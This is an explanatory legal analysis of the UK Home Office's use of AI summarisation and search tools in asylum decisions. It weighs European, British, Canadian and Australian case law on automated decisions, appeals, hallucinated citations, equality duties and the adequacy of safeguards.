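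A Dutch court examined the effect of this kind of secrecy in the SyRI case in February 2020. SyRI combined data from different public bodies, such as tax, benefits and housing records, to identify people who might be committing fraud, and produced risk reports on those who deserved investigation. The authorities had no duty to notify those people individually, and the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

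The District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a risk report was not itself a penalty. But a report had a significant effect on a person's private life, and someone who did not know about it could not defend themselves against it. Because of the government's secrecy, the court also could not check how the system worked, including the government's claim that SyRI used a fairly simple model and did not learn from data.

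An asylum lawyer can cite SyRI against the argument that a tool is harmless because a human investigates afterwards. The judgment does not settle the legal position of ACS, which does not score people or search for fraud, and uses information the applicant gave for his claim. As the decision of a Dutch district court, it also does not bind a British judge. The Home Office would still struggle to use the Dutch government's best argument for secrecy, that disclosure helps people cheat, because reading a summary of his own interview would not help an applicant do so.

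The EU Court of Justice considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She won a ruling requiring Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce it because they thought she had already been told enough.

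The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step if she could not understand it. The agency might meet the standard by telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would balance her rights against the agency's.

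This works fairly well for a credit score. The agency can change one figure, such as her income or number of past addresses, and see whether the score changes. It works less well for a summary, because ACS doesn't produce an outcome that can be recalculated. The Home Office could add the Iraqi man's second militia visit to his summary, but only the official could say whether she would then have granted asylum, and she might not know. A copy of the summary would be more useful to him than an explanation of how the model wrote it.

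The judgment also covers only automated decisions in the SCHUFA sense, so an asylum seeker in Germany or France would first have to show that their decision was one. Like SCHUFA, it does not bind British courts. But the judges' approach to trade secrets would be a sensible model for handling the prompts behind ACS. If the Home Office fears that publishing them would create a security risk, it could show them to a judge instead.

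### Can an appeal cure the flaw?

A government can argue that none of this matters much if a judge later examines the claim properly. Article 13 of the European Convention gives anyone with an arguable complaint under it the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. The European Court of Human Rights held in *M.S.S.* that when someone says removal would expose him to torture, the remedy must include close, independent and rigorous scrutiny. The remedy must also automatically suspend removal and be effective in practice as well as in law.

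*I.M. v. France* (2012) concerned a remedy that existed mainly in theory. French police arrested a Sudanese student who had entered from Spain on false papers. He asked for asylum, but the authorities treated his claim as an abuse and put it into a fast procedure. He had five days instead of the usual 21 to prepare a full application in French, while in detention. The asylum office interviewed him for about half an hour and refused him. He had 48 hours to challenge his removal in the administrative court. An appeal to the specialist asylum court would not have stopped the removal, which was halted only by an interim order from the European Court of Human Rights.

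The specialist court later recognised him as a refugee. The European Court of Human Rights still found a breach of Article 13, because the deadlines, the detention and the language barrier had made the French remedies hard for him to use. It did not object to fast procedures in general, so a government that used AI to refuse claims faster would not automatically breach Article 13, but it would risk breaching it if applicants had too little time to find the mistakes.

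The UK's ordinary asylum appeal is a much stronger remedy than the one I.M. had. An appeal normally suspends removal, and the First-tier Tribunal hears evidence and decides the claim for itself. The Iraqi man can tell the judge about the second militia visit and point to answer 58 of the transcript. He doesn't need to know that ACS left the visit out, or even that ACS exists. For someone with a good lawyer and a full hearing, an appeal probably cures most errors in a summary.

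It is less reliable for other applicants. Some never appeal, and someone without a lawyer may not realise which answer matters. If a summary contained an invented inconsistency and the official repeated it in the refusal letter, the applicant may have to defend his honesty at the hearing.

The Home Office can also certify a claim as "clearly unfounded", which removes the right of appeal and leaves only judicial review. A judge would then focus on whether the official acted lawfully, so a bad summary could matter a great deal. Open Rights Group's barristers warn that decisions based on the summaries may contain material errors of fact. The Court of Appeal's test in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) requires that the mistake concern an established and objectively verifiable fact, that the applicant not be responsible for it, and that it played a material part in the reasoning.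 The transcript could easily prove that a death threat was invented. Proving that the invention influenced the official would be harder without the summary. The government's duty to be candid with the court in judicial review might lead it to disclose the summary, but only after the applicant has found a reason to bring the case.

Even the ordinary appeal is slow. At the end of 2025 more than 100,000 people were waiting for the outcome of an asylum appeal, and judges were allowing 36% of the appeals they decided. That success rate is a good reason not to treat a Home Office refusal as reliable in itself, but it provides very little evidence about AI.

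The figures predate the national rollout of ACS in April 2026. APS had reached every unit by July 2025, but the queue was so long that few claims refused with its help could have reached a judge by December. Appeals also succeed for reasons unrelated to the original official's work, such as new evidence. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so we cannot infer from these figures that the unchallenged refusals were right or that 36% of them were wrong.

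Researchers won't be able to tell the effect of ACS from later figures alone. If faulty summaries made 2% of appealed refusals wrong and judges corrected every one, the success rate would rise by at most about two percentage points. The rate was 51% in early 2023, before either tool existed, and has since moved by far more than that for other reasons. To find the effect, they would need to know which officials had received a summary, and then look for appeals that succeeded because of something the applicant had already said in the interview.

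Leaving mistakes to the tribunal is also expensive. The barristers cite a Times report that an asylum appeal costs around £4,000. In the pilot, ACS saved 23 minutes per case, or about 3,800 hours over 10,000 cases. Assuming an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, that saving is worth about £115,000, which 29 extra appeals would cancel out.

### Two decisions that cited sources nobody could find

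Some errors are much easier to discover. A Moroccan woman fled to the UK with her child and said she had suffered forced child marriage, rape and years of severe domestic abuse. She believed that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim. In the refusal letter, its official relied on a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) on Morocco as evidence that women in her position could get enough protection there.

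On 14 July 2026 a judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, found that nobody could produce this document. According to the legal news site The Law Platform, the Home Office first pointed to an archive that did not contain it, and its own country information team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed", and he thought the references to it had hallmarks of AI use. He considered it "an extremely serious failing" if an AI system had invented the document, and compared relying on it to relying on bogus evidence.

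The Home Office later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed in the proceedings. An official may therefore have given the wrong name to a real source, but that would explain only part of what went wrong, because the note made no general finding that women at risk of forced marriage or violence at home would be safe in Morocco. It described continuing problems, including widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit law against marital rape.

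A Home Office spokesperson did not respond to the judge's remarks about AI. The department said it was restoring order to the asylum system by increasing removals and that it assessed every claim individually on the latest evidence. The woman's appeal was still pending in late July. The barrister Lee (2026), who tracks such incidents in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, had not found the judgment behind a Guardian report that is probably about this case.

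If AI was involved, it is unclear which tool the official used. A general chatbot seems a more likely source than APS, which searches real Home Office documents, and inspectors had also found officials misusing ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters. The origin of the reference matters less to the woman than its effect. According to the Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use*, these notes fulfil a legal duty to give caseworkers reliable country information. An official who relies on a nonexistent note lacks that information.

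*Horvath v. Canada* involved a similar mistake, probably without AI. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, describes a man who received refugee protection in Canada in 2016. Someone later told the Canadian government that he had a conviction in Hungary for harassing his former partner between 2015 and 2017. He said he had not known about the conviction, and that the Hungarian police force he used to work for had invented the charges in retaliation.

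A division of the Immigration and Refugee Board took away his status in 2024. Refugee law excludes people who committed a serious non-political crime before arriving, so the board had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. Without naming a case, the board member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. On 3 November 2026, Justice Angus Grant found that no Federal Court judgment contained the quotation.

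The invented quotation answered the central question in the case, and the judge found other errors too. He thought it "completely unclear" where the quotation had come from, and sent the case back for a new decision. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case or an accurate paraphrase of the law.

The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that nobody had raised AI in the proceedings and that he did not believe the board member had used it. He suspected carelessness, since the government had given the board a large amount of case law. The board says it directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions. There is no good reason to count *Horvath* as an AI case, but it is useful because the man won without having to show how the mistake happened. An applicant harmed by an AI hallucination should be able to do the same.

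In both cases, someone could discover the mistake by looking for the source, because CPINs are public and a lawyer can search the Federal Court's judgments for a quotation. Even so, the Canadian board's decision stood for about two years. The Moroccan woman's case had presumably been before the First-tier Tribunal already, so the missing CPIN may have gone unnoticed through an entire appeal.

People are finding many more such mistakes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents in the UK by late October 2026, up from the two or three Lee knew of in February 2025. He warns that a listing does not prove that anyone used AI. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people or companies without outside lawyers. An asylum seeker who uses a chatbot because he cannot find a lawyer may therefore add a false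 citation of his own to his appeal.

Nobody could compile a similar list of facts that ACS left out. If the Iraqi man's official writes, "You have not claimed that the militia were looking for you personally", his lawyer can use answer 58 to show that this is false. But the official might write only that he faces no greater danger than his neighbours. He could not tell from the letter whether she had read answer 58 and thought it unimportant, or had missed it because the summary did not mention it. He could still argue that she gave no reasons on an important point, but he could not report a fault in the tool, and the same prompt might omit similar facts from the next applicant's summary.

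### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of relying on individuals to correct errors. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly earnings. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a language model, but it made a very large number of mistakes.

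Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her as having hidden income from the welfare agency and calculate a debt she did not owe.

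The government expected recipients to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. Many could not find the payslips, did not understand the calculation, or paid because they assumed the government was right. In 2020, after conceding in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

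From 2017, some people won individual appeals and no longer had to pay, because tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. But the government did not appeal these rulings to a higher court, and that level of the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Officials kept using the same method against everyone else for more than two years.

Asylum applicants are in one respect in a weaker position than people who received Robodebt letters, which at least stated how much the government thought they owed. The UK's First-tier Tribunal does not routinely publish its asylum decisions. A judge could correct the Iraqi man's refusal without anyone at the Home Office learning that a summary had caused it.

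The Home Office could prevent this by keeping every ACS summary on the applicant's file. When a judge allows an appeal because of something the applicant said in his interview, a specialist could check whether the summary left it out. The department would also need to check some refusals that nobody appealed, because people who have no lawyer or have already left the country are the least likely to report a mistake.

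## How can a court judge whether the safeguards are enough?

A British court would probably find it easier to quash one asylum refusal that relied on a faulty AI summary than to stop the Home Office from using the tool. The refused applicant only has to show what went wrong with his own claim, whereas someone challenging the tool has to prove how it affects many people's claims, and the Home Office holds most of the evidence. No British court is known to have decided either kind of case about a generative AI tool, so lawyers have to rely on judgments about hospitals, detention centres, police cameras and trafficking.

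### Challenging one decision or the whole system

Suppose the Iraqi man challenges his refusal because the caseworker overlooked answer 58, in which he said that militiamen had asked for him by name. He has to show that the answer was relevant, that she failed to consider it, and that considering it might have changed the result. He does not have to prove that ACS often leaves out such answers, or even that it caused her mistake.

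Judges examine such refusals unusually closely. The standard comes from *Bugdaycay v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1987), in which the Home Office wanted to send a Ugandan named Musisi to Kenya. The Home Secretary had not taken into account evidence that Kenya had handed other Ugandan refugees back to Uganda. The House of Lords quashed the decision without ruling on whether Kenya was safe. According to the judgment, as quoted by Open Rights Group's barristers, a decision that may put someone's life at risk needs the most rigorous examination to ensure that it is "in no way flawed". This standard would help the Iraqi man, whose caseworker also overlooked evidence of danger. But it applies to the reasoning in one person's case and does not set how accurate a tool must be.

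The Home Office can also end such a case by withdrawing the refusal and deciding the claim again, which helps the applicant but means the court does not examine the tool. A judge can occasionally rule on the case anyway. Solicitors Journal's *CHD v Secretary of State for Defence* describes a 2026 case in which the government refused to relocate an Afghan logistics officer, then withdrew the refusal at the last minute. Mr Justice Saini still gave a full judgment because the circumstances could affect other cases.

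A challenge to a whole system needs evidence about the full range of cases it handles. The Court of Appeal took this approach in 2015, when it struck down the rules for fast-track appeals by detained asylum seekers. The court said a few aberrant decisions would not have been enough.

Claimants also face procedural obstacles. Only a victim can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act, so Open Rights Group could not bring an Article 3 claim by itself, though it could probably use other grounds. Claimants must normally go to court within three months. ACS went live in April 2026, so they would now probably have to challenge its use in a recent case or a recent refusal to suspend it.

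### When does a risk of mistakes make a policy unlawful?

Almost any policy creates some risk that an official will act unlawfully. In *R (on the application of A) v Secretary of State* (2021), the Supreme Court explained when that risk makes the policy itself unlawful. A convicted child sex offender challenged guidance on when the police should tell parents about a person's record. He argued that the guidance did not make clear enough that the police should usually hear from that person first.

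The court upheld the guidance. A policy is unlawful if it authorises or encourages officials to break the law, or if its requirements make clear from the outset that an identifiable number of cases will be handled unlawfully. According to the barristers Knight and Moffett (2021), the judges rejected a looser test of whether a policy created an "unacceptable risk of illegality".

A second judgment on the same day shows how much room this leaves for mistakes. It concerned a policy that let immigration officers treat an asylum seeker as an adult if his appearance and demeanour very strongly suggested that he was significantly over 18. The court found the policy lawful even though officers will sometimes mistake a child for an adult, as 39 Essex Chambers' *R(BF(Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department [2021] UKSC 38* (2021) reports.

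As written, the Home Office's rule for ACS seems to pass this test, because it requires caseworkers to read all the evidence. A claimant would have to argue that workloads make the rule impossible to follow. Tuckett's survey offers some support, since 217 of 252 decision-makers disagreed that their targets were at the right level and 211 said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. But the survey closed before the ACS rollout and did not cover whether decision-makers had time to read whole transcripts.

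Article 3 probably adds a stricter test. Open Rights Group's barristers cite *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005) and a passage in the 2021 judgment for the rule that a public authority must not adopt a policy that exposes people to a significant risk of treatment that Article 3 forbids. A policy could therefore fail this test and be unlawful even if it contains no instruction to break the law.

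Munjaz was a patient in a high-security hospital that sometimes kept patients in seclusion for long periods, with fewer medical reviews than the national code recommended. He lost his case, and Lord Bingham thought the hospital's policy would prevent ill-treatment if staff operated it properly. The Home Office could say the same about ACS. A claimant would answer that the Home Office has no good evidence that staff do operate ACS properly.

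Neither judgment specifies how large a risk must be to count as significant. On the invented figures used earlier, about one applicant in a thousand would wrongly lose his claim because of a bad summary. An applicant's lawyer could argue that even this risk is too high if a link to the transcript might prevent the error.

### Did the Home Office find out enough?

A department can also act unlawfully by adopting a tool without learning enough about it. A minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this duty of inquiry the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case in which the House of Lords held that the Education Secretary had no adequate basis for ordering a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation.

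Open Rights Group's barristers consider this duty "heightened" for ACS and APS. They think the Home Office is at significant risk of breaching it unless it does the following:

- measures how often each tool produces inaccurate output
- adequately assesses whether the tools make asylum decisions worse
- assesses the risk of bias and discrimination
- compares the tools with other ways of saving time
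- keeps monitoring all of this after the rollout

The Home Office has done some of this for ACS, in the pilot and the later sample checks. Its record on APS is much weaker, because it never published an error rate and has stopped testing the tool. However, the Home Office's evaluation describes APS answers with references, so the barristers who criticised the tool were wrong to assume that it gives none.

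The barristers also found no public evidence that the department had considered alternatives. They suggest rewriting dense country notes, using an ordinary word search, indexing transcripts or hiring more caseworkers. A judge would probably not choose between these options, because departments have wide freedom to decide how to save time. APS can find a relevant passage worded differently from the official's question, which a word search cannot do. But if nobody at the Home Office considered an index, the department would struggle to show that choosing a summary was an informed decision.

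A claimant's main obstacle is that judges usually let the department decide how much inquiry is enough. They intervene only if no reasonable department could have thought it had the information it needed. The argument therefore looks stronger against APS than against ACS.

### Bias in software that someone else built

The nearest British precedent on software bought by a public body is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police used facial recognition cameras to look for people on watchlists. The manufacturer would not reveal details of the software's training data because they were commercially confidential.

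The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The police had never tried to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, though the judges did not find that it was biased.

The Home Office also uses a company's model, and in February 2026 it declined to describe the training data, calling it the "proprietary information" of the organisations that created it. After *Bridges*, a supplier's secrecy does not excuse a public body from making its own inquiries. The Home Office can test for bias without the training data, for example by comparing how often ACS omits an important fact from interviews in Tigrinya and in Arabic, or from men's and women's accounts of sexual violence.

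The police also argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal did not think this was enough to satisfy the duty, partly because humans make mistakes too. The Home Office would face the same difficulty if it relied on its caseworkers to catch biased summaries.

But the Home Office has done more than South Wales Police had. In its evaluation, it looked for differences between groups and reported none, but acknowledged that the ACS pilot was too small to test this fully. A judge might accept that for a pilot but not for a national rollout. The department has not published its equality assessment, so outsiders cannot tell what else it considered. The Equality Act also contains exceptions for immigration, which make the argument harder to make than it was against the police.

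A claimant can win on equality grounds even if the court upholds the policy. In a 2026 case about a Ghanaian woman detained at Heathrow, the judge rejected the challenge to the underlying detention policy but found a breach of the equality duty, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD*.

### A safeguard that worked only on paper

Mrs Justice Jefford (2025), in *AH&IS -v- SSHD*, considered the cases of two men with serious mental health problems whom the Home Office had detained at Brook House, an immigration removal centre near Gatwick. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how a court can examine a safeguard that staff fail to use.

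Under rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules, a doctor must report any detainee whose health detention is likely to harm, whom the doctor suspects of having suicidal intentions, or who may be a torture victim. The Home Office must then review whether to keep detaining that person. Staff placed both men under constant supervision because of the risk that they would harm themselves. But no doctor reported either man for a health risk or suicidal intentions. Figures for the whole centre suggested that this was normal:

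| At Brook House | 2022 | 2023 | June 2023 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plans opened for risk of self-harm or suicide | 216 | 239 | 260 |
| Constant supervisions | 104 (to October) | Not available | 67 |
| Reports that detention was likely to harm health | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Reports of suspected suicidal intentions | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Article 3 requires the state to have a system that reduces the risk of inhuman treatment to a reasonable minimum, without imposing an impossible or disproportionate burden. Jefford held that the system must have good rules and also work in practice, though not perfectly. She found it "inconceivable" that an effective system would produce so few reports. The Home Office's witness mostly described how the system was supposed to work and did not explain the low number of reports.

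With ACS, the Home Office again relies on a rule that would protect people if staff followed it. The gap between the 22% failure rate and the seven reports from caseworkers raises doubts about whether they do. Caseworkers may have read the transcripts and ignored the bad summaries. If so, the Home Office could show this from its records of which files they opened, provided it keeps them.

The legal comparison is weaker because the two men were in state custody and the detention itself was harming them. The Home Office had also received years of warnings, including from a public inquiry into abuse at Brook House in 2017. ACS has been in national use for about seven months, so a judge would probably allow more time to fix it.

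A 2024 case that Jefford discussed, *R (SAG) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, may be a closer match because it concerned paperwork. The Home Office took 70 days on average to answer people at risk of destitution who asked to be allowed to claim public funds. Mr Justice Johnson held that the system breached Article 3 because it had no adequate way to identify urgent requests quickly. He accepted that one caseworker's mistake does not prove that a system is bad, but he treated the average as fair evidence of how this one worked. By the same reasoning, a failure rate from a representative sample could be evidence against ACS, even though one man's bad summary could not.

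Such victories tend to be narrow. In a supplementary judgment in *AH, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, Jefford (2026) set out declarations that cover only Brook House from 28 July 2023 to 11 March 2024. She found fault with how the system was implemented, not with its design, and would not have ordered the Home Office to investigate or build a better one. In 2025, Mrs Justice Lang dismissed a much broader claim about the response to the Brook House inquiry. She thought the court was not suited to a wide-ranging review of immigration detention. A challenge to the Home Office's use of AI would therefore probably do better if it focused on one safeguard, such as the rule that caseworkers read the whole transcript.

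### Evidence that officials refused to consider

The High Court's *AYA, EXR, HRE, GIP and KAG v Secretary of State* (2026) was about people who said they were victims of trafficking and whom the government wanted to send to France. Officials normally decide within five days whether there are reasonable grounds to believe such a claim. Until September 2025, anyone whose claim they rejected could ask them to reconsider, for example because of a new medical report. The Home Office then removed this right for people it planned to send to France or certain other countries.

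On 10 July 2026, Mr Justice Sheldon ruled the change unlawful. The Modern Slavery Act requires a robust and effective system for identifying victims, and he held that officials could not have one if they disregarded important evidence because it arrived late. He noted that 79% of the reasonable-grounds decisions reconsidered in 2025 became positive. The figure was 77% for the later, fuller decision on whether someone is a victim, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Secretary acted unlawfully by denying victims of trafficking an effective process*.

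These figures show that reconsideration identified many victims whom officials had missed, which was the point that mattered. They do not mean that 79% of all refusals were wrong, because people with new evidence are more likely to ask for reconsideration. Garden Court Chambers' *Home Secretary unlawfully denied victims of trafficking the right to request reconsideration* reports that the government said it would seek permission to appeal.

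A lawyer could compare an official who ignores late evidence with one who never sees answer 58 because the summary left it out. In both cases, a person may lose protection because of how the Home Office organised the work. But the Home Office told officials in the trafficking guidance not to reconsider, whereas it tells those using ACS to read everything. Most asylum applicants can also appeal to a judge who hears the evidence afresh. The comparison is therefore strongest for people who lose that appeal because the Home Office certifies their claims as clearly unfounded.

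The ruling also shows that a department that knows the alternatives may have met its duty of inquiry even if it then makes a bad choice. The claimants won the case but lost their argument that the Home Office had not found out enough before changing the guidance. Officials had told ministers about less drastic options, such as allowing reconsideration from abroad.

### What if human decisions are worse?

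The Home Office could reasonably answer that its caseworkers make many mistakes without AI. In 2023/24, only 52% of the asylum decisions it checked met its own quality standard, according to Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*. For the year to October 2025, the figure was 54% by Tuckett's calculation and 62% by the Home Office's, against a target of 75%.

A decision can fail this standard and still reach the right result. In the latest year, reviewers gave only 6% of decisions the lowest grade, which is for decisions that are probably wrong or contain a serious error on matters such as safeguarding. Thoughts on Immigration calls this rate "unrealistically generous", because 39% of appeals decided between July and September 2025 succeeded. The two figures are hard to compare, since the 6% covers grants as well as refusals, but another check also suggests that the 6%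 may be too low. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 were likely to be incorrect because they lacked enough evidence.

AI therefore has plenty of room to improve first decisions, for example through the prompts about overlooked facts that Ellen Hertz and colleagues suggest. Even Open Rights Group's barristers accept that making long transcripts easier to absorb would probably help officials find the relevant facts.

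Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 applicants. A tool prevents 30 of those refusals but causes ten new ones, so the total falls to 40. If one of those ten people challenges his refusal, an official still has to examine his claim properly, however many other people the tool has helped.

The average should count for more when a judge considers whether to stop the Home Office from using the tool. The tool protects 30 people who would be refused without it, and they also have a right not to face torture. A judge should not treat the old process as safe merely because its errors are familiar.

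The average is a weak justification for errors that the department could easily prevent. If links to the transcript would have saved eight of the ten, the Home Office could not justify omitting the links by pointing to the 30. It would have to show that the links were impractical or would cause harm, for example because officials trusted linked statements too readily.

The Home Office cannot currently rely on this argument for ACS, because its evaluation found that the tool saved time but found no improvement in decision quality. The saved time could lead to better decisions if caseworkers used it for longer interviews, since more than half of interviews overran their two-hour slot in the six months to November 2025. But caseworkers could equally use it to decide more cases.

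### Why is there no accepted accuracy threshold?

Open Rights Group's barristers find no generally accepted benchmark, in Britain or internationally, for how accurate such a tool must be. European bodies are working on technical standards for AI, but a single accuracy threshold for asylum summaries would be hard to set.

One difficulty is that a tool's error rate depends on what is counted. Suppose a tool gets 99% of individual statements right, and each summary contains 20 statements. If the errors are independent, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one. A supplier could advertise the tool as 99% accurate while a campaigner called almost a fifth of its summaries faulty, and both would be right. Neither figure would include information that the summaries wrongly left out.

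The Home Office's quality scores have the same problem. According to Tuckett's figures for the year to October 2025, 54% of decisions were satisfactory, but reviewers considered the outcome correct in 94%. A court would have to decide which of these figures an AI tool should match.

Some errors are also more serious than others. A wrong date may be harmless in one claim but destroy the applicant's credibility in another. A tool with a higher error rate may be safer if its mistakes are easier to find.

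What the tool is compared with also matters. The government's own AI incubator, quoted by the barristers, asks whether a tool should match an expert or an average worker. It points out that if human work is treated as perfect by definition, no tool can be better.

Judges are unlikely to settle these questions by setting a numerical limit themselves. In *SAG*, Johnson set no deadline for decisions and warned courts against imposing unrealistic burdens. A judge could more easily ask whether the Home Office had set its own limit before the rollout, why it chose that limit and what it would do if the tool exceeded it. The department has published no such limit for ACS.

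### Three designs for the same interview

Suppose the Home Office had to defend three different tools in court, each of which had processed the Iraqi man's interview.

An index would list the answers in which he talks about the militia, his brother's arrest and his journey, with links to the transcript. This would probably be the easiest design to defend. The barristers think such a tool "might be invaluable". The Home Office would still need to test how often the index missed important answers, and whether it missed more for some nationalities or languages. The Home Office would also need to keep the rule that caseworkers read the whole transcript, in case the index missed answer 58.

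Lawyers would disagree about whether a caseworker could ever skip the answers that the index did not list. The Home Office might argue that nobody needs to read ten pages about a bus journey as carefully as the rest of the interview. The man's lawyer would reply that the caseworker cannot know those pages are irrelevant until she has read them. They might also disagree about whether to tell him about the index, though his argument for being told would be weaker than if the tool had written a summary, because an index adds no new account of what he said.

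The second tool would write a summary without references, as ACS did in the pilot. The rule about reading the transcript would then be the main safeguard, so the Home Office should be able to prove that caseworkers follow it. The barristers want an audit trail and technical measures that make officials view the source material. The department would probably also need to measure omissions, check enough summaries to detect problems that affect particular groups, and explain why it had not added links. Showing the man the summary before the decision would protect him further.

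The Home Office would argue that the reading rule, together with the right of appeal, is already enough. The *Munjaz* judgment supports that argument, because the policy would be safe if staff operated it properly. A claimant would use the Brook House judgment to argue that the court must look at what staff actually do. The outcome could depend on access logs. If they showed that most caseworkers kept the transcript open for an hour or more, the challenge would probably fail, but the Home Office would struggle to call the rule a safeguard if many never opened it.

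A tool that recommended refusing the man would be much harder to defend. Caseworkers should at least read the file and record their own view before seeing the recommendation, then give reasons that do not depend on it. The Home Office would need to test the tool for bias, tell applicants about it and monitor how often caseworkers disagreed with it. If they almost never did, a court might treat the refusals as solely automated decisions, which would trigger further duties under data protection law.

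Some lawyers would say that no safeguards could make the tool acceptable, because nobody can reliably measure whether it identifies a real risk of torture. Others would answer that human judgment has the same weakness, and that a recommendation is lawful if the official decides for herself. *Bugdaycay* does not forbid such a tool, but a judge applying that case would look very closely for signs that the recommendation had replaced the official's reasoning.

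The Home Office could avoid much of this dispute by letting the tool recommend only grants. The barristers themselves suggest that AI might be more suitable for straightforward cases in which the applicant has a clear right to refugee status. A mistaken grant does not return anyone to torture, though it may matter for other reasons, such as security. Like Canada's immigration department, the Home Office would still have to teach its staff that a missing recommendation is not a reason to refuse a claim. It would also have to check that the tool did not overlook strong claims from particular groups.
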